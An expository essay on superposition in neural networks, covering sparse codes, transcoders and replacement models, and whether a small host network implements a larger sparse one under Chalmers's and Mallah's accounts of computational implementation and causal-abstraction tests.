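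Each input was active 2 per cent of the time, so about two were active at once. When trained on squared error, the network still settled on the naive solution, computing half the ReLUs and ignoring the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of the naive solution's. Adding a constant to the naive solution's ignored outputs helped only slightly, leaving its loss 26 times as high as the trained network's.

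The standard deviation of the per-feature errors divided by their mean measures how evenly the error was spread. This ratio is 1 when a network handles half the features perfectly and ignores the other half, and training with squared error gave 0.999. Every exponent tried from 2.5 to 8 gave a ratio between 0.028 and 0.046, so the even spread doesn't depend on using the fourth power. The result was stable over ten training runs.

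In the trained network, each input connects to a set of five to seven neurons, its *codeword*, with weights of about 0.34, and to all the other neurons with weights of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so the network reads each feature from the same neurons that encode it.

The best evidence for the codewords comes from an intervention in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations from one input's codeword to the neurons of another input's codeword. For every pair whose codewords had the same length, the largest output was then the one for the second input. Which neurons are active therefore determines which feature the network reads, and the exact sizes of their activations matter little.

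For positive inputs, the network produces about 0.81 times the correct value, because shrinking every output also reduces interference in the many inactive ones. Under the lower bound from Borobia and colleagues described in the previous section, a single input fully on must still disturb the other 99 outputs by at least 0.08 (root mean square, averaged over all the inputs).

The codewords resemble the random sparse wiring of Hänni and colleagues, and training arrived at them without anyone building them in. This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition when the loss favours it. (It is also partly a case of a researcher correcting his own work, since Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.)

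This computation is very simple, though. Each output depends on one input, so the emulated network is a row of 100 units with no connections between them. The kind of organisation that might matter for a mind needs units that affect one another over several steps. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether the same solution appears in deeper networks, or whether training ever produces the error-correcting layers that long chains of computation need. They also trained a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its errors were again evenly spread, but they did not check it for codewords.

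### Codes for other tasks

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, found a similar code in a network that performs a different task. The network receives a weighted mixture of a few tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary much larger than its width. It has to give equal probability to exactly those tokens, whatever their weights.

A *Bloom filter* is a standard way to store a set in little memory. It assigns each possible member a few positions in a row of bits, and adding a member to the set turns its positions on. An item passes the test for membership if all its positions are on. Members always pass, but a non-member occasionally passes too, because the members have together turned on all its positions.

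The trained network seems to work in much the same way. Its weights give each token a sparse set of positions, and the input is the sum of those sets. The hidden layer flattens the totals, so a position used by three tokens has about the same value as a position used by one. A token gets a high output only if all its positions are on. The network's mistakes also fit this account. On rare inputs, one extra token whose positions were all covered by the correct tokens received about the same probability as they did, and tokens with a single uncovered position received less.

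In the AND construction and the ReLU network, interference means that every active feature slightly disturbs many others, whereas Gibson's network nearly always selects the right tokens but occasionally makes an outright error. Flattening the totals removes small variations in these codes, much as a memory chip restores voltages to their proper levels. Gibson can't yet explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal, and says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

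Training doesn't always produce a sparse code. *Compressed Computation*, which despite its title studies ANDs rather than the ReLU task, trained a network on every pair of inputs and reports dense circuits, whereas the theoretical construction has sparse ones. On another AND task, Adler and colleagues found in 2025 that the signs of the learned weights showed traces of their own routing scheme, according to Shi and colleagues. Networks can evidently share neurons in quite different ways on similar tasks.

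### Sparse features in language models

Nobody has a list of the functions a language model ought to compute, so we have no equivalent of the 50-ReLU baseline. Researchers work backwards from the activations instead. Their main tool has been the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions, with a penalty that keeps most of the features at zero.

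In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Artificially raising or lowering features changed the model's output in ways that fitted their apparent meanings.

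This is roughly what one would expect if the model held a very large number of sparse features in superposition. But the evidence is weaker than it appears. The penalty enforces much of the sparsity, and about 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstruction also misses up to 35 per cent of the variance. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

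A sparse autoencoder also describes what one layer stores, not how the model computed it. Finding a computed feature in the activations wouldn't settle this either. Shi and colleagues note that a suitable random layer already lets someone read off the AND of every pair of inputs, even though nothing in the network uses those ANDs. Raising a feature and seeing the output change is better evidence because it shows that later layers respond to that direction, but it doesn't show which features the network used to compute that feature.

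### Replacement models

To study the computation itself, researchers train a *transcoder*, a sparse network that receives the same input as one of the model's neuron layers and learns to predict that layer's output. It uses a much wider layer, in which only a few units are active at a time. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace circuits through transcoders and trained them on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and how easily people could interpret the features.

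Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all the neuron layers of an 18-layer language model. In their *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the original neuron layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, in which researchers can trace how one sparse feature influences another. This is the closest existing model to the larger sparse network that Elhage and colleagues imagined. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, researchers at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method.

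According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder has the same most likely next token as the original model on 50 per cent of prompts. This is far better than chance, since a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. But disagreement on the other half of the prompts is a long way from the small, bounded errors that the constructions guarantee.

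For individual prompts, researchers often use a second version whose output matches the original model's exactly. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model, which uses only the transcoder's predictions, from the *local* replacement model, which adds an error term at each layer. The error term is the difference between the prediction and what the original neurons produced, so adding it gives every layer its original output. This match is no evidence about the features, because it would be just as exact if they predicted nothing and the error terms supplied everything. The useful measure is how much of the computation the error terms account for.

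Suppose that a future transcoder needed no error terms and matched the original on every prompt. In one sense the host would then emulate it automatically, since the host's outputs would be the replacement model's outputs. But the replacement model learned to imitate the host, so agreement is what its training aimed at, and many networks with different inner workings have the same outputs. Before one could say that the host runs the replacement model, the intermediate features would have to correspond to steps that the host itself goes through. (A poor match isn't conclusive in the other direction, because the host might emulate a sparse network that training failed to find.)

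*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found this problem in a small logical network whose real circuit was known. A cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the network's behaviour but explained it incorrectly. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this mistake. They penalise active features, and a feature that writes directly to a late layer removes the need for an intermediate one. The previous section's one-layer host similarly got "$x$ and ($y$ or $z$)" right by adding up ANDs without using the intermediate OR. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

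### Which larger network?

The designer of a hand-built host starts from the emulated network and works out the weights. For a trained host, someone has to infer the emulated network, and several candidates may fit. The three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet contain about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million features, excluding those that never became active, and nothing in the model singles out one of these lists as correct. There is more than one candidate even for the ReLU network, whose task is known exactly. The host could be a poor emulation of 100 ordinary ReLUs or a better one of 100 ReLUs with a slope of 0.81. The claim that a language model implements a larger network is therefore incomplete until someone specifies that network, and two people who specify different ones could both be right about the same host.

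## Does the host network have the emulated network's states and transitions?

Hänni and colleagues built their hosts by hand to emulate known networks, so these hosts are the best place to ask whether a host runs a larger network or only reproduces its outputs. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) states what a physical system must do to implement a given computation, which provides a natural test. He was writing about automata in general, so applying his conditions to superposition goes beyond his claims.

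### Putnam's rock

Chalmers was answering the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that implementation is trivial. Putnam used *finite-state automata* (FSAs), machines that are in one of a fixed list of states at each step and have a table giving the next state. Suppose an FSA alternates between A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the others "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the table requires. The same kind of labeling works for any FSA without inputs. If this were enough for implementation, rocks would implement every such FSA, and anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for a mind would have to accept that rocks have minds.

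Chalmers replied that matching the table for seven minutes is not enough. The rock must satisfy a *strong conditional* for every line of the table: if it were in a state labelled A, however it got there, it would move to a state labelled B. If the morning had been slightly warmer, the rock would have taken a different path, and Putnam gives no reason to think that it would still have followed the table. The conditionals also cover lines that a particular run never uses. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, gives the example of an adding machine, which must be built so that it would have given correct answers to sums that nobody entered.

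Strong conditionals are too easy to satisfy. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, which runs through its states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Chalmers showed that the rock then implements any automaton without inputs, including its unused lines, if combinations of clock and dial readings are labelled suitably. Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. A device that always outputs 0, if it also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, implements an automaton that goes through all the steps of testing whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers attributed this problem to the states of an FSA, which are single labels with no internal parts.

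### Automata with parts

His remedy was the *combinatorial state automaton* (CSA), whose state is a list of components. Each component has a finite number of possible values, called substates, and its own rule, which gives its next value from the current values of the components and the inputs. A physical system implements a CSA if it meets these conditions:

- Its internal state decomposes into physical substates, one for each component.
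- A mapping takes the physical substates to the formal ones, and similar mappings cover inputs and outputs.
- For every formal transition, a strong conditional holds: if the system were in a state and received an input that map to the start of the transition, this would cause it to enter a state and produce an output that map to the end.

A physical system is very unlikely to implement a CSA with many components by chance. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values. This CSA has at least $10^{1000}$ transitions, and each one is a separate constraint on the physical system.

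Some critics think the definition is still too permissive. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like Putnam's. Sprevak argues that giving each component its own region of space does not rule out such cases. But he also finds it plausible that Chalmers's conditions are necessary, so a host network that failed them would plausibly not implement the emulated network on his view either.

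### Two host layers for each step

An emulated circuit can be treated as a CSA with one component for each feature. Hänni and colleagues use features that are either on or off, so 1,000 features make a list of 1,000 zeros and ones. A circuit's gates differ from layer to layer, but a CSA's rules never change, so the list also needs a component that keeps count of the layers.

The host has two layers for each layer of the circuit, which Borobia and colleagues describe as a layer of ANDs alternating with a layer of error correction. The correction layer keeps interference from building up. It reads every feature, rewrites each active one by adding 1 or −1 to a random set of neurons, and rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding works if the total is less than 1/3 away from that number. According to Hänni and colleagues, a circuit with $m$ features, at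 most $s$ of them active at once, needs a host about $m^{2/3}s^2$ neurons wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features with three active, that is 900 neurons.

The mapping then uses only the host's activations after each correction layer. Component $k$ has the value 1 if the read-off of feature $k$ is close to 1, and the value 0 if it is close to 0. If any read-off is close to neither, the activations correspond to no formal state. How close the read-offs must be depends on how much error an implementation can tolerate. Chalmers also requires the substates to belong to independent parts of the system, which overlapping directions may not be. For now, each read-off value counts as a substate.

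When Chalmers redescribes a Turing machine as a CSA, he says it matters little whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one transition or two. The same should be true of the two host layers that compute an AND and then clean it up. Sprevak, however, thinks that what counts as a single operation is part of how a machine works, and that translating the machine into a CSA loses this information. Even so, the host carries out every step of the emulated circuit in the right order, and each step causes the next.

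Missing steps would be a more serious problem. One of Brown's objections is that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step. The one-layer host that skipped the intermediate "$y$ or $z$" implements, at best, an automaton that goes straight from the inputs to the answer. A claim that a host runs a circuit therefore has to be about an automaton with a state for every layer.

The deep host reproduces the emulated network's transitions well on sparse states. Hänni and colleagues' single-layer results cover any pattern with at most $s$ active features, including patterns that no input to the circuit would produce. A layer also responds only to the activations it receives, so setting those activations by hand would produce the same next state. Putnam's rock has no comparable transitions from states it never actually enters.

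The theorem for whole circuits does allow for exceptions, on a "negligible" fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit sparse. In this kind of mathematics, a negligible fraction is one that shrinks faster than any power of $1/m$. If $s$ is fixed, the number of sparse inputs grows only as $m^s$, so for large enough $m$ the exceptions add up to less than one input. At practical sizes a few may remain, as they did in the earlier example with 10,000 neurons. (The paper only sketches the proof of this theorem.)

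### The missing states

A CSA has a transition from every combination of its components' values, and the host is accurate only when few features are active. With 1,000 on-off features and at most three active, the number of states is

$$1 + 1{,}000 + 499{,}500 + 166{,}167{,}000 = 166{,}667{,}501.$$

The unrestricted automaton has $2^{1000}$ states, or about $10^{301}$. The sparse ones make up fewer than two in $10^{293}$.

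Chalmers requires the mapping to cover every formal state. He does not accept that a conditional about a transition holds merely because the system never enters the state where the transition begins. If some transitions are missing, he says, there is a clear sense in which the system has not fully implemented the automaton.

Perhaps a better designer could make the host work on dense states too? Geometry rules this out if fixed read-offs have to recover the features. Deciding whether a read-off is above or below 1/2 divides the activation space along a flat boundary, and there is one boundary for each feature. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $m$ flat boundaries create at most

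$$\binom{m}{0} + \binom{m}{1} + \dots + \binom{m}{d}$$

regions, which is less than $2^m$ whenever $d$ is less than $m$. For the five features and two neurons of the pentagon, the limit is 16 regions for 32 on-off patterns. For 1,000 features and 500 neurons, read-offs could recover at most 51 per cent of the patterns, however the host computed its activations.

The definition does not require the mapping to use read-offs. A large enough lookup table could pick out many more patterns, since the pentagon gives 31 of its 32 on-off patterns different activations. But the observer would be the one using the table, and the host's next layer can use only its own weights. In the example that computed all pairwise ANDs of 1,000 inputs, if one member of a pair were on along with 499 other inputs, the pair's read-off would be about 25 when the correct answer is 0. A typical state of the unrestricted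 automaton has about 500 features on. Error correction would not work in such a state either, because with 900 neurons, about ten active features would write to each neuron, and the totals would often fall outside the range from −2 to 2.

If features can take intermediate values, some states share the same activations, so even a lookup table cannot distinguish them. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 fully on give the same activations as feature 2 on at 0.618, but in the emulated network these two states can have different successors. The strong conditionals would then require the same physical state to cause two different results, which is impossible under any mapping. Both states are sparse, with only one or two of the five features active, so limiting the number of active features does not always prevent collisions.

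### Failing outside the operating range

Someone who thinks the host implements the emulated network could argue that its failures in dense states fall outside its operating range, like a memory chip's failures when it overheats. Chalmers's wording seems to support this. He requires a transition to happen in "all (or perhaps most) situations" in which the system is in the relevant state, and he leaves open whether to exclude extraordinary environmental circumstances. Sprevak adds that what counts as reliable probably varies with context.

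But a chip can overheat in any formal state, and at normal temperatures a memory of 1,000 bits can hold any of the $2^{1000}$ patterns. A dense pattern is itself one of the formal states. The phrase "perhaps most" applies to the situations in which a system might be in a given state, so it doesn't justify leaving out most of the states.

A more careful defender could state the transitions one gate at a time. When a component depends on only a few others, Chalmers lets its conditional mention only those. An AND gate for $x$ and $y$ then needs four conditionals, one for each combination of its two inputs, and a layer of 1,000 gates needs 4,000 instead of $2^{1000}$. All four combinations occur in sparse states, so the host carries out all four transitions for every gate. The other 998 features now count as part of the situation, and "perhaps most" does apply to situations.

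When $x$ and $y$ are both on, the gate nearly always works if we weight the patterns of the other features by how often they arise in use, but almost never if we count the patterns equally. The other 998 features have $2^{998}$ possible patterns, and the gate gives the wrong answer in nearly all of them. It works in the 999 patterns with at most three features active, where the other features are all off or only one of them is on.

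Chalmers's text supports counting all situations equally, because he says the transition has to happen however similar or dissimilar the situation is to the actual one. Weighting them by how often they occur would also make implementation depend on the data the network happens to receive. The same weights could implement the large network when processing ordinary text, then stop implementing it on a stream of unusual inputs that activated more features. That is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's view that implementation depends on a system's own causal structure.

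Engineers already exclude some combinations of values without objection. Some calculators store each decimal digit in four bits, which have sixteen patterns, and use only ten of them. A circuit that mishandles the other six is not defective, because the automaton it is specified to implement has digits with ten values, not four independent bits. Someone who argues that the host network implements the emulated one can likewise specify an automaton that includes only sparse combinations of values.

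### An automaton with only sparse states

If we keep the 1,000 features and the rules that connect them, but admit only states with at most three active features, the host must account for 166,667,501 states in each layer, which are the ones it handles well.

Chalmers's treatment of Turing machines offers a precedent, though he does not use it this way. He treats each square of the tape as a component whose value includes a flag showing whether the machine's head is there. A tape of 1,000 squares has $2^{1000}$ possible patterns of flags, but only the 1,000 patterns with a single flag ever occur. Chalmers says that restrictions on the initial state and the transition rules ensure this. Nobody expects a machine built for one head to work properly when two flags are set.

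A Turing machine's rules move the flag and never create a second one. A circuit's rules may increase the number of active features, which is why Hänni and colleagues call a circuit sparse on an input only if the input and every intermediate layer are sparse. Three active features form three pairs, so a layer that computes ANDs of different pairs turns on at most three outputs and stays within the limit of three. With higher limits this can fail, because four active features form six pairs and six form fifteen. In a circuit made only of such ANDs, activity can also die out, since two active features turn on at most one output and one turns on none. Gates that copy features to the next layer would keep the activity going, but three copies and three ANDs make six active outputs, which is over the limit. NOT gates are worse, because a layer that negates ten different features has at least seven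 active outputs in every sparse state.

A circuit that does useful work and stays sparse therefore has to turn features off about as fast as it turns others on, for instance with gates of the form "$x$ and not $y$". If it doesn't, the restricted automaton has to lose more states. Suppose feature $x$ turns on ten gates in the next layer whenever it is on. The restricted automaton then has to exclude all 499,501 sparse states that include $x$. Feature $x$ is always off in the states that remain, so in practice the automaton has 999 features.

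If the network receives new input at every step, the restriction has to cover inputs as well, because the environment can switch on a fourth feature even when the circuit's own rules never would. It is unclear whether any trained language model keeps to a strict limit. The figure of fewer than 300 active features per token in Claude 3 Sonnet was an average, so a particular input could activate far more.

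One could raise the limit instead, but the host would have to be much wider. By the formula for the host's width, going from three active features to four raises the requirement from 900 neurons to 1,600, which is more than the circuit's own 1,000 units per layer. With a million features, the host is no smaller than the circuit once the limit reaches ten active features. These figures ignore logarithms and constant factors, and a different construction might do better. With this one, though, a designer cannot include many more states and still have a host smaller than the network it emulates.

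### Is it still the larger network?

The restricted automaton has the same features as the unrestricted one, the same connections between them and the same rule for every gate. It differs only in omitting some states and transitions. One could therefore argue that it is the larger network, described with its normal conditions of use included.

However, the restriction removes almost all of the larger network's states. The sparse automaton has fewer states than a set of 28 ordinary switches. Its features are also less independent. Any three can take all eight combinations of on and off, but once three are on, the other 997 must be off. Chalmers says a CSA is hard to implement because its parts are "independently variable", and here they vary independently only in groups of three or fewer.

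The comparison with 28 switches proves less than it seems to because it only counts states. An FSA can have the same number of states as a CSA, and Chalmers introduced CSAs because the number of states does not capture how a system's parts affect one another. A machine with 28 switches could go through a matching sequence of states without having anything that corresponds to a particular AND gate. The flags on the Turing machine's tape are even more constrained than the sparse features, since no two can be on at once, yet Chalmers counts every square as a component.

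If someone built the larger network with a separate physical unit for every feature, an experimenter could force 500 of its units on and each gate would still respond correctly to its own two inputs. This network implements the unrestricted automaton. It also implements the restricted one, whose conditionals are a subset of the unrestricted automaton's. The host satisfies only that subset. Both networks therefore implement the restricted automaton, provided that the circuit stays sparse and that overlapping directions can count as components, but they are not equivalent. They would behave differently in dense states, which both might never enter. This difference matters to a theory of mind only if unused counterfactuals can affect experience.

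Elhage and colleagues wrote that networks simulate "larger, highly sparse networks". On Chalmers's definition, the host implements the larger network only if sparsity is part of the automaton's specification. If sparsity only describes how the larger network usually behaves, the automaton also includes non-sparse states, and the host does not implement it.

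## Can overlapping directions count as separate parts?

So far, we have treated the value of each read-off as a separate substate. Chalmers's definition does not allow this as it stands, because he requires each component of a CSA to correspond to a distinct physical region. A host in superposition has fewer neurons than features, so it cannot give each feature its own neuron.

Under that rule, the host implements only its own smaller network. But Chalmers conceded that the rule might seem arbitrary and asked whether overlapping physical states could also serve as components. He was sure only that some independence condition is necessary, because without one a CSA is no harder to implement than an automaton whose states have no parts.

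### One wheel, two bits

A small counter shows why. It has two on-off components, a high bit and a low bit, and cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11. The low bit flips at every step, and the high bit flips whenever the low bit is on. We can turn this CSA into an FSA by giving each whole state a single label from 0 to 3. A wheel with four positions that advances one notch per step implements this FSA, since it would move to the correct next position from any starting position.

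Now suppose that components need not occupy separate regions. We can then define each bit by a set of wheel positions:

| Wheel position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bit | off | off | on | on |
| Low bit | off | on | off | on |

At every position of the wheel, each bit has exactly one value, and every transition of the counter holds as a strong conditional, so the wheel implements the two-part counter. But the wheel has only one moving part, and nothing in it corresponds to the low bit acting on the high bit.

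The same recipe works for any CSA. If a system implements the FSA version, we can define the substate for each value of each component as the collection of all physical states that map to whole states in which the component has that value. The system then implements the CSA too. Since a clock and a dial can implement every FSA without inputs, they would also implement every CSA without inputs, even one with a thousand components, and Putnam's problem would return.

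Chalmers thinks the problem with these mappings is that they are global. If each component's value can be any function of the whole system's state, we lose the idea that the system works through interactions between separate parts.

### Virtual memory

The strict rule also excludes systems that clearly do implement their programs. Chalmers's example is *virtual memory*, in which a computer stores a program's data wherever it has free space and tracks the location with a pointer, so no variable has a fixed region of its own.

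He suggested accommodating such cases with either a more flexible independence condition, which he did not spell out, or a two-stage definition. In the first stage, the machine has to implement, under the strict rule, a more complex CSA that includes the pointers. In the second, that CSA has to bear an appropriate relation to the program's own CSA. This relation is purely mathematical, so it raises no further questions about physics or causation.

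The two-stage definition looks promising for superposition, though Chalmers did not apply it there. In the first stage, the host implements its own network under the strict rule, provided it keeps each activation in a separate place. The second stage applies a fixed formula, under which a feature is on when its read-off exceeds 1/2. The host also has enough states, since 900 neurons with 16 bits per activation have $2^{14{,}400}$ combinations of values, far more than the $2^{1000}$ patterns of 1,000 features.

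Virtual memory keeps its variables separate, whereas superposed features share the same neurons at the same time. At any given moment, each variable in virtual memory has a location that no other variable is using, and the program can overwrite one variable without disturbing the rest.

Chalmers also did not say which mathematical relations are appropriate, so the collapse argument applies here too. Under the strict rule, a clock and a dial implement a two-component CSA because they occupy separate regions. A contrived enough relation would connect that CSA to any other CSA that has no inputs. Without some limit on the relation, we can't use the two-stage definition to determine whether the host implements the emulated network.

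### What a component may reveal

Even requiring separate regions doesn't exclude every false implementation. Chalmers describes a system in which each region receives, at every step, a copy of every region's contents. Each region then contains a record of the whole previous state, so a mapping can assign that region whatever value the automaton requires. With three regions, the contents triple at every step, and after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times their original size. Chalmers concluded that no realistic system could work like this but accepted that his definition needed another constraint.

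Mallah argues in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that much more ordinary systems raise the same problem. His example is a weighing scale, which adds weights much as a neuron adds its inputs. Suppose that weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units can each sit in their own spot on the scale. The total, from 0 to 15, then shows exactly which weights are present. If we map the totals 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 to "prime" and the rest to "not prime", the scale implements a test for prime numbers, although it only adds. With eight weights, an observer can even reverse the meaning of two of them, so that an empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

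In such cases the mapping does the computing. Mallah's remedy is to limit what the physical variables behind a component may reveal, with two rules:

- They must not reveal the earlier component values that determined the component's present value, except where that value itself gives them away.
- They must not reveal the present values of the other components.

The scale breaks the rule about earlier values because its pointer shows all four weights, and the wheel breaks the rule about present values because its position gives both bits.

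Superposed features also break these rules if we apply them strictly. A read-off uses many neurons, and anyone who knows those neurons' activations can infer a good deal about other features. Even the read-off's exact value carries some information about them. In the pentagon, if only one feature is on, a reading of 0.309 for feature 1 means that the active feature is one of feature 1's neighbours, and −0.809 means that it is one of the other two.

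But Mallah describes the rules as sufficient, not necessary, and he relaxes them for a pointer whose position varies slightly with things that should not affect it. We may divide the pointer's positions into non-overlapping ranges, assign each range a single formal value, and test independence using only the ranges. For the host, the natural ranges are "above 1/2" and "below 1/2". If a third input raises the reading for an AND from 1 to 1.05, the reading stays in the same range, so the range gives no information about that input.

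This relaxation makes little difference for the weighing scale. Primes and non-primes alternate so often between 0 and 15 that the mapping needs eleven ranges. Seven of these contain only one total, so knowing the range is still enough to determine all four weights.

The relaxation gives the best case for treating superposed features as independent, but it requires an extension of what Mallah says. He applies ranges to an underlying variable such as a pointer's position, whereas a read-off is a sum over many variables. (Elsewhere he does accept formal values that are weighted sums of physical ones.)

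Mallah makes another exception for components that share all their physical variables. In a grid of bits with exactly one bit on, that bit's row number and column number both depend on the whole grid, but he counts them as independent because rows and columns belong to the grid's own structure. This exception is less useful here because an ordinary layer of neurons has no rows or columns. We can reorder the neurons, along with their weights, without changing what the layer does.

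### How freely can the features vary?

In the earlier example, a host has ten thousand neurons and a million features. If the features have random directions, turning one on typically shifts each of the other read-offs by about 0.01. With 50 features on, the typical error is about 0.07, and hardly any read-off crosses the rounding threshold of 1/2. With 2,500 on, the typical error is 0.5, and about 160,000 inactive features read as on. An experimenter can therefore turn individual features on and off without changing the rounded values of the others, as long as few are on at once.

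Before rounding, the read-offs cannot all vary independently. In a space of $d$ dimensions, any set of more than $d$ directions is *linearly dependent*, which means that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. For the pentagon, the five arrows sum to zero. With a million features and ten thousand neurons, some set of at most 10,000 read-offs determines all the others exactly, whichever directions are chosen.

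The features are independent only after rounding and only a few at a time. Whether that is enough to avoid the collapse depends on how freely the mapping can define substates. The collapse argument works because we can make a substate out of any collection of whole states. If a substate has to be a fixed readout with a threshold, we lose most of that freedom.

Requiring a linear mapping excludes some false implementations but not all of them, as the wheel shows. Suppose its four positions are the corners of a square, in order. The counter's low bit is on at positions 1 and 3, which are opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear read-off therefore cannot recover this counter from the wheel. But it can recover a counter that goes through 00, 01, 11 and 10, because each of that counter's bits is on at two adjacent corners.

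The restriction excludes far more mappings when there are more states. The host with 900 neurons and 1,000 features has 166,667,501 sparse states. An arbitrary mapping can divide these into "on" and "off" in $2^{166{,}667{,}501}$ ways. A linear read-off with a cut-off can produce at most about $2^{17{,}000}$ of these divisions.

Even so, the read-offs have more than enough capacity to encode a circuit themselves. A thousand read-offs from 900 neurons contain 900,000 weights, while the wiring of a thousand two-input gates can be written in about 20,000 bits. The observer's read-offs could therefore select the gates, with the host supplying little more than the activity being read. To find out whether the features are parts of the host, we have to change them and see what happens.

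### Swapping values between runs

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a formal framework for such tests, called *causal abstraction*. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that earlier versions could not handle high-level variables made from overlapping sets of low-level ones, which are typical in neural networks. They extend the theory to cover these variables, so that an experimenter can translate the activations into a new set of variables without losing information, change one of these, and translate back.

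The standard test is an *interchange intervention*. Take a network that receives four items and has to say whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. One possible algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. To test whether the network contains a part for "the first pair matches", we proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on an input in which both pairs match, so the correct output is "yes".
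2. Run it on another input in which the first pair differs, and record the value of the supposed part.
3. Run the first input again, but replace the part's value with the recorded one.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, whose output changes to "no", and check whether the network's output changes too.

The share of such trials in which the two outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

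In the hand-built hosts, the corresponding test on a single feature should nearly always succeed. If $x$ is on and we add the direction for $y$ to the activations, the next layer's read-off for the "$x$ and $y$" gate rises to about 1, just as the gate would turn on in the emulated circuit.

Testing all the features at once is harder. The translation is one-to-one, so 900 activations become 900 new variables. The usual form of the test requires different parts of the algorithm to use different variables, so it allows at most 900 parts per layer. That is enough for features that are only rotated relative to the neurons, but not for 1,000 superposed features. An experimenter would have to test those in batches, with a different translation for each batch.

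The test also lets the experimenter insert values from several runs into one run. Combining one active feature from each of ten sparse runs produces a state with ten active features, and a host built for three will probably fail. The host passes only if the experimenter uses only sparse combinations, so the previous section's restriction on states has to apply to interventions too.

### When any translation is allowed

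Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that interchange interventions become uninformative if the translation can be any one-to-one function. Under the following assumptions, some translation makes any algorithm for a task match any network that solves it:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences and digital images do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
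- From every layer, each possible output is reachable by some setting of the activations.
- The network has a neuron for each variable in the algorithm, in a compatible order, plus a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The proof works because a real number can hold unlimited information. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many activation patterns, while each new variable can take uncountably many values. The translation can therefore give every pattern its own value in *each* new variable, so any one of these variables identifies the entire pattern and the input that produced it.

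Swapping these variables between runs creates combinations that the network never produces on its own. The translation maps each combination back to an activation pattern for which the network happens to give the algorithm's answer, so the translation contains the answers the algorithm would give after every swap.

This closely resembles Chalmers's system in which every region holds a copy of everything. Mallah's rules would exclude it, because each variable reveals all the others. It also needs numbers with infinitely many digits, whereas a 16-bit number can take only 65,536 values. The theorem does not cover a host that emulates a million features per layer with ten thousand neurons, because such a host has fewer neurons than variables. The theorem does show that matching interventions alone cannot establish that a network has particular parts.

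The experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on the matching-pairs task and compared using no translation, a linear translation, and a non-linear translation made by a ten-layer reversible network. With linear translations, accuracy for the algorithms that check pairs dropped substantially in the third layer. With the non-linear translation, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex translations reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

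They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model has to predict "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Non-linear translations matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer translation scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

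An untrained model can't do the task, so the translation must have supplied the missing computation. It did so partly by memorising, since accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences were different from those in training. (Non-linear translations did not succeed everywhere. For an algorithm that simply copies the first item in the matching task, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a translation network that was too small.)

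Linear translations distinguished trained models from untrained ones better. Their accuracy on the largest language model roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to 100 per cent only after full training. But it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so linear translations may also learn some of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal justification for preferring linear translations.

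One reason to prefer linear read-offs in superposition is that the host network's next layer can compute them directly, since every neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A ten-layer translation is a separate network that the host does not contain.

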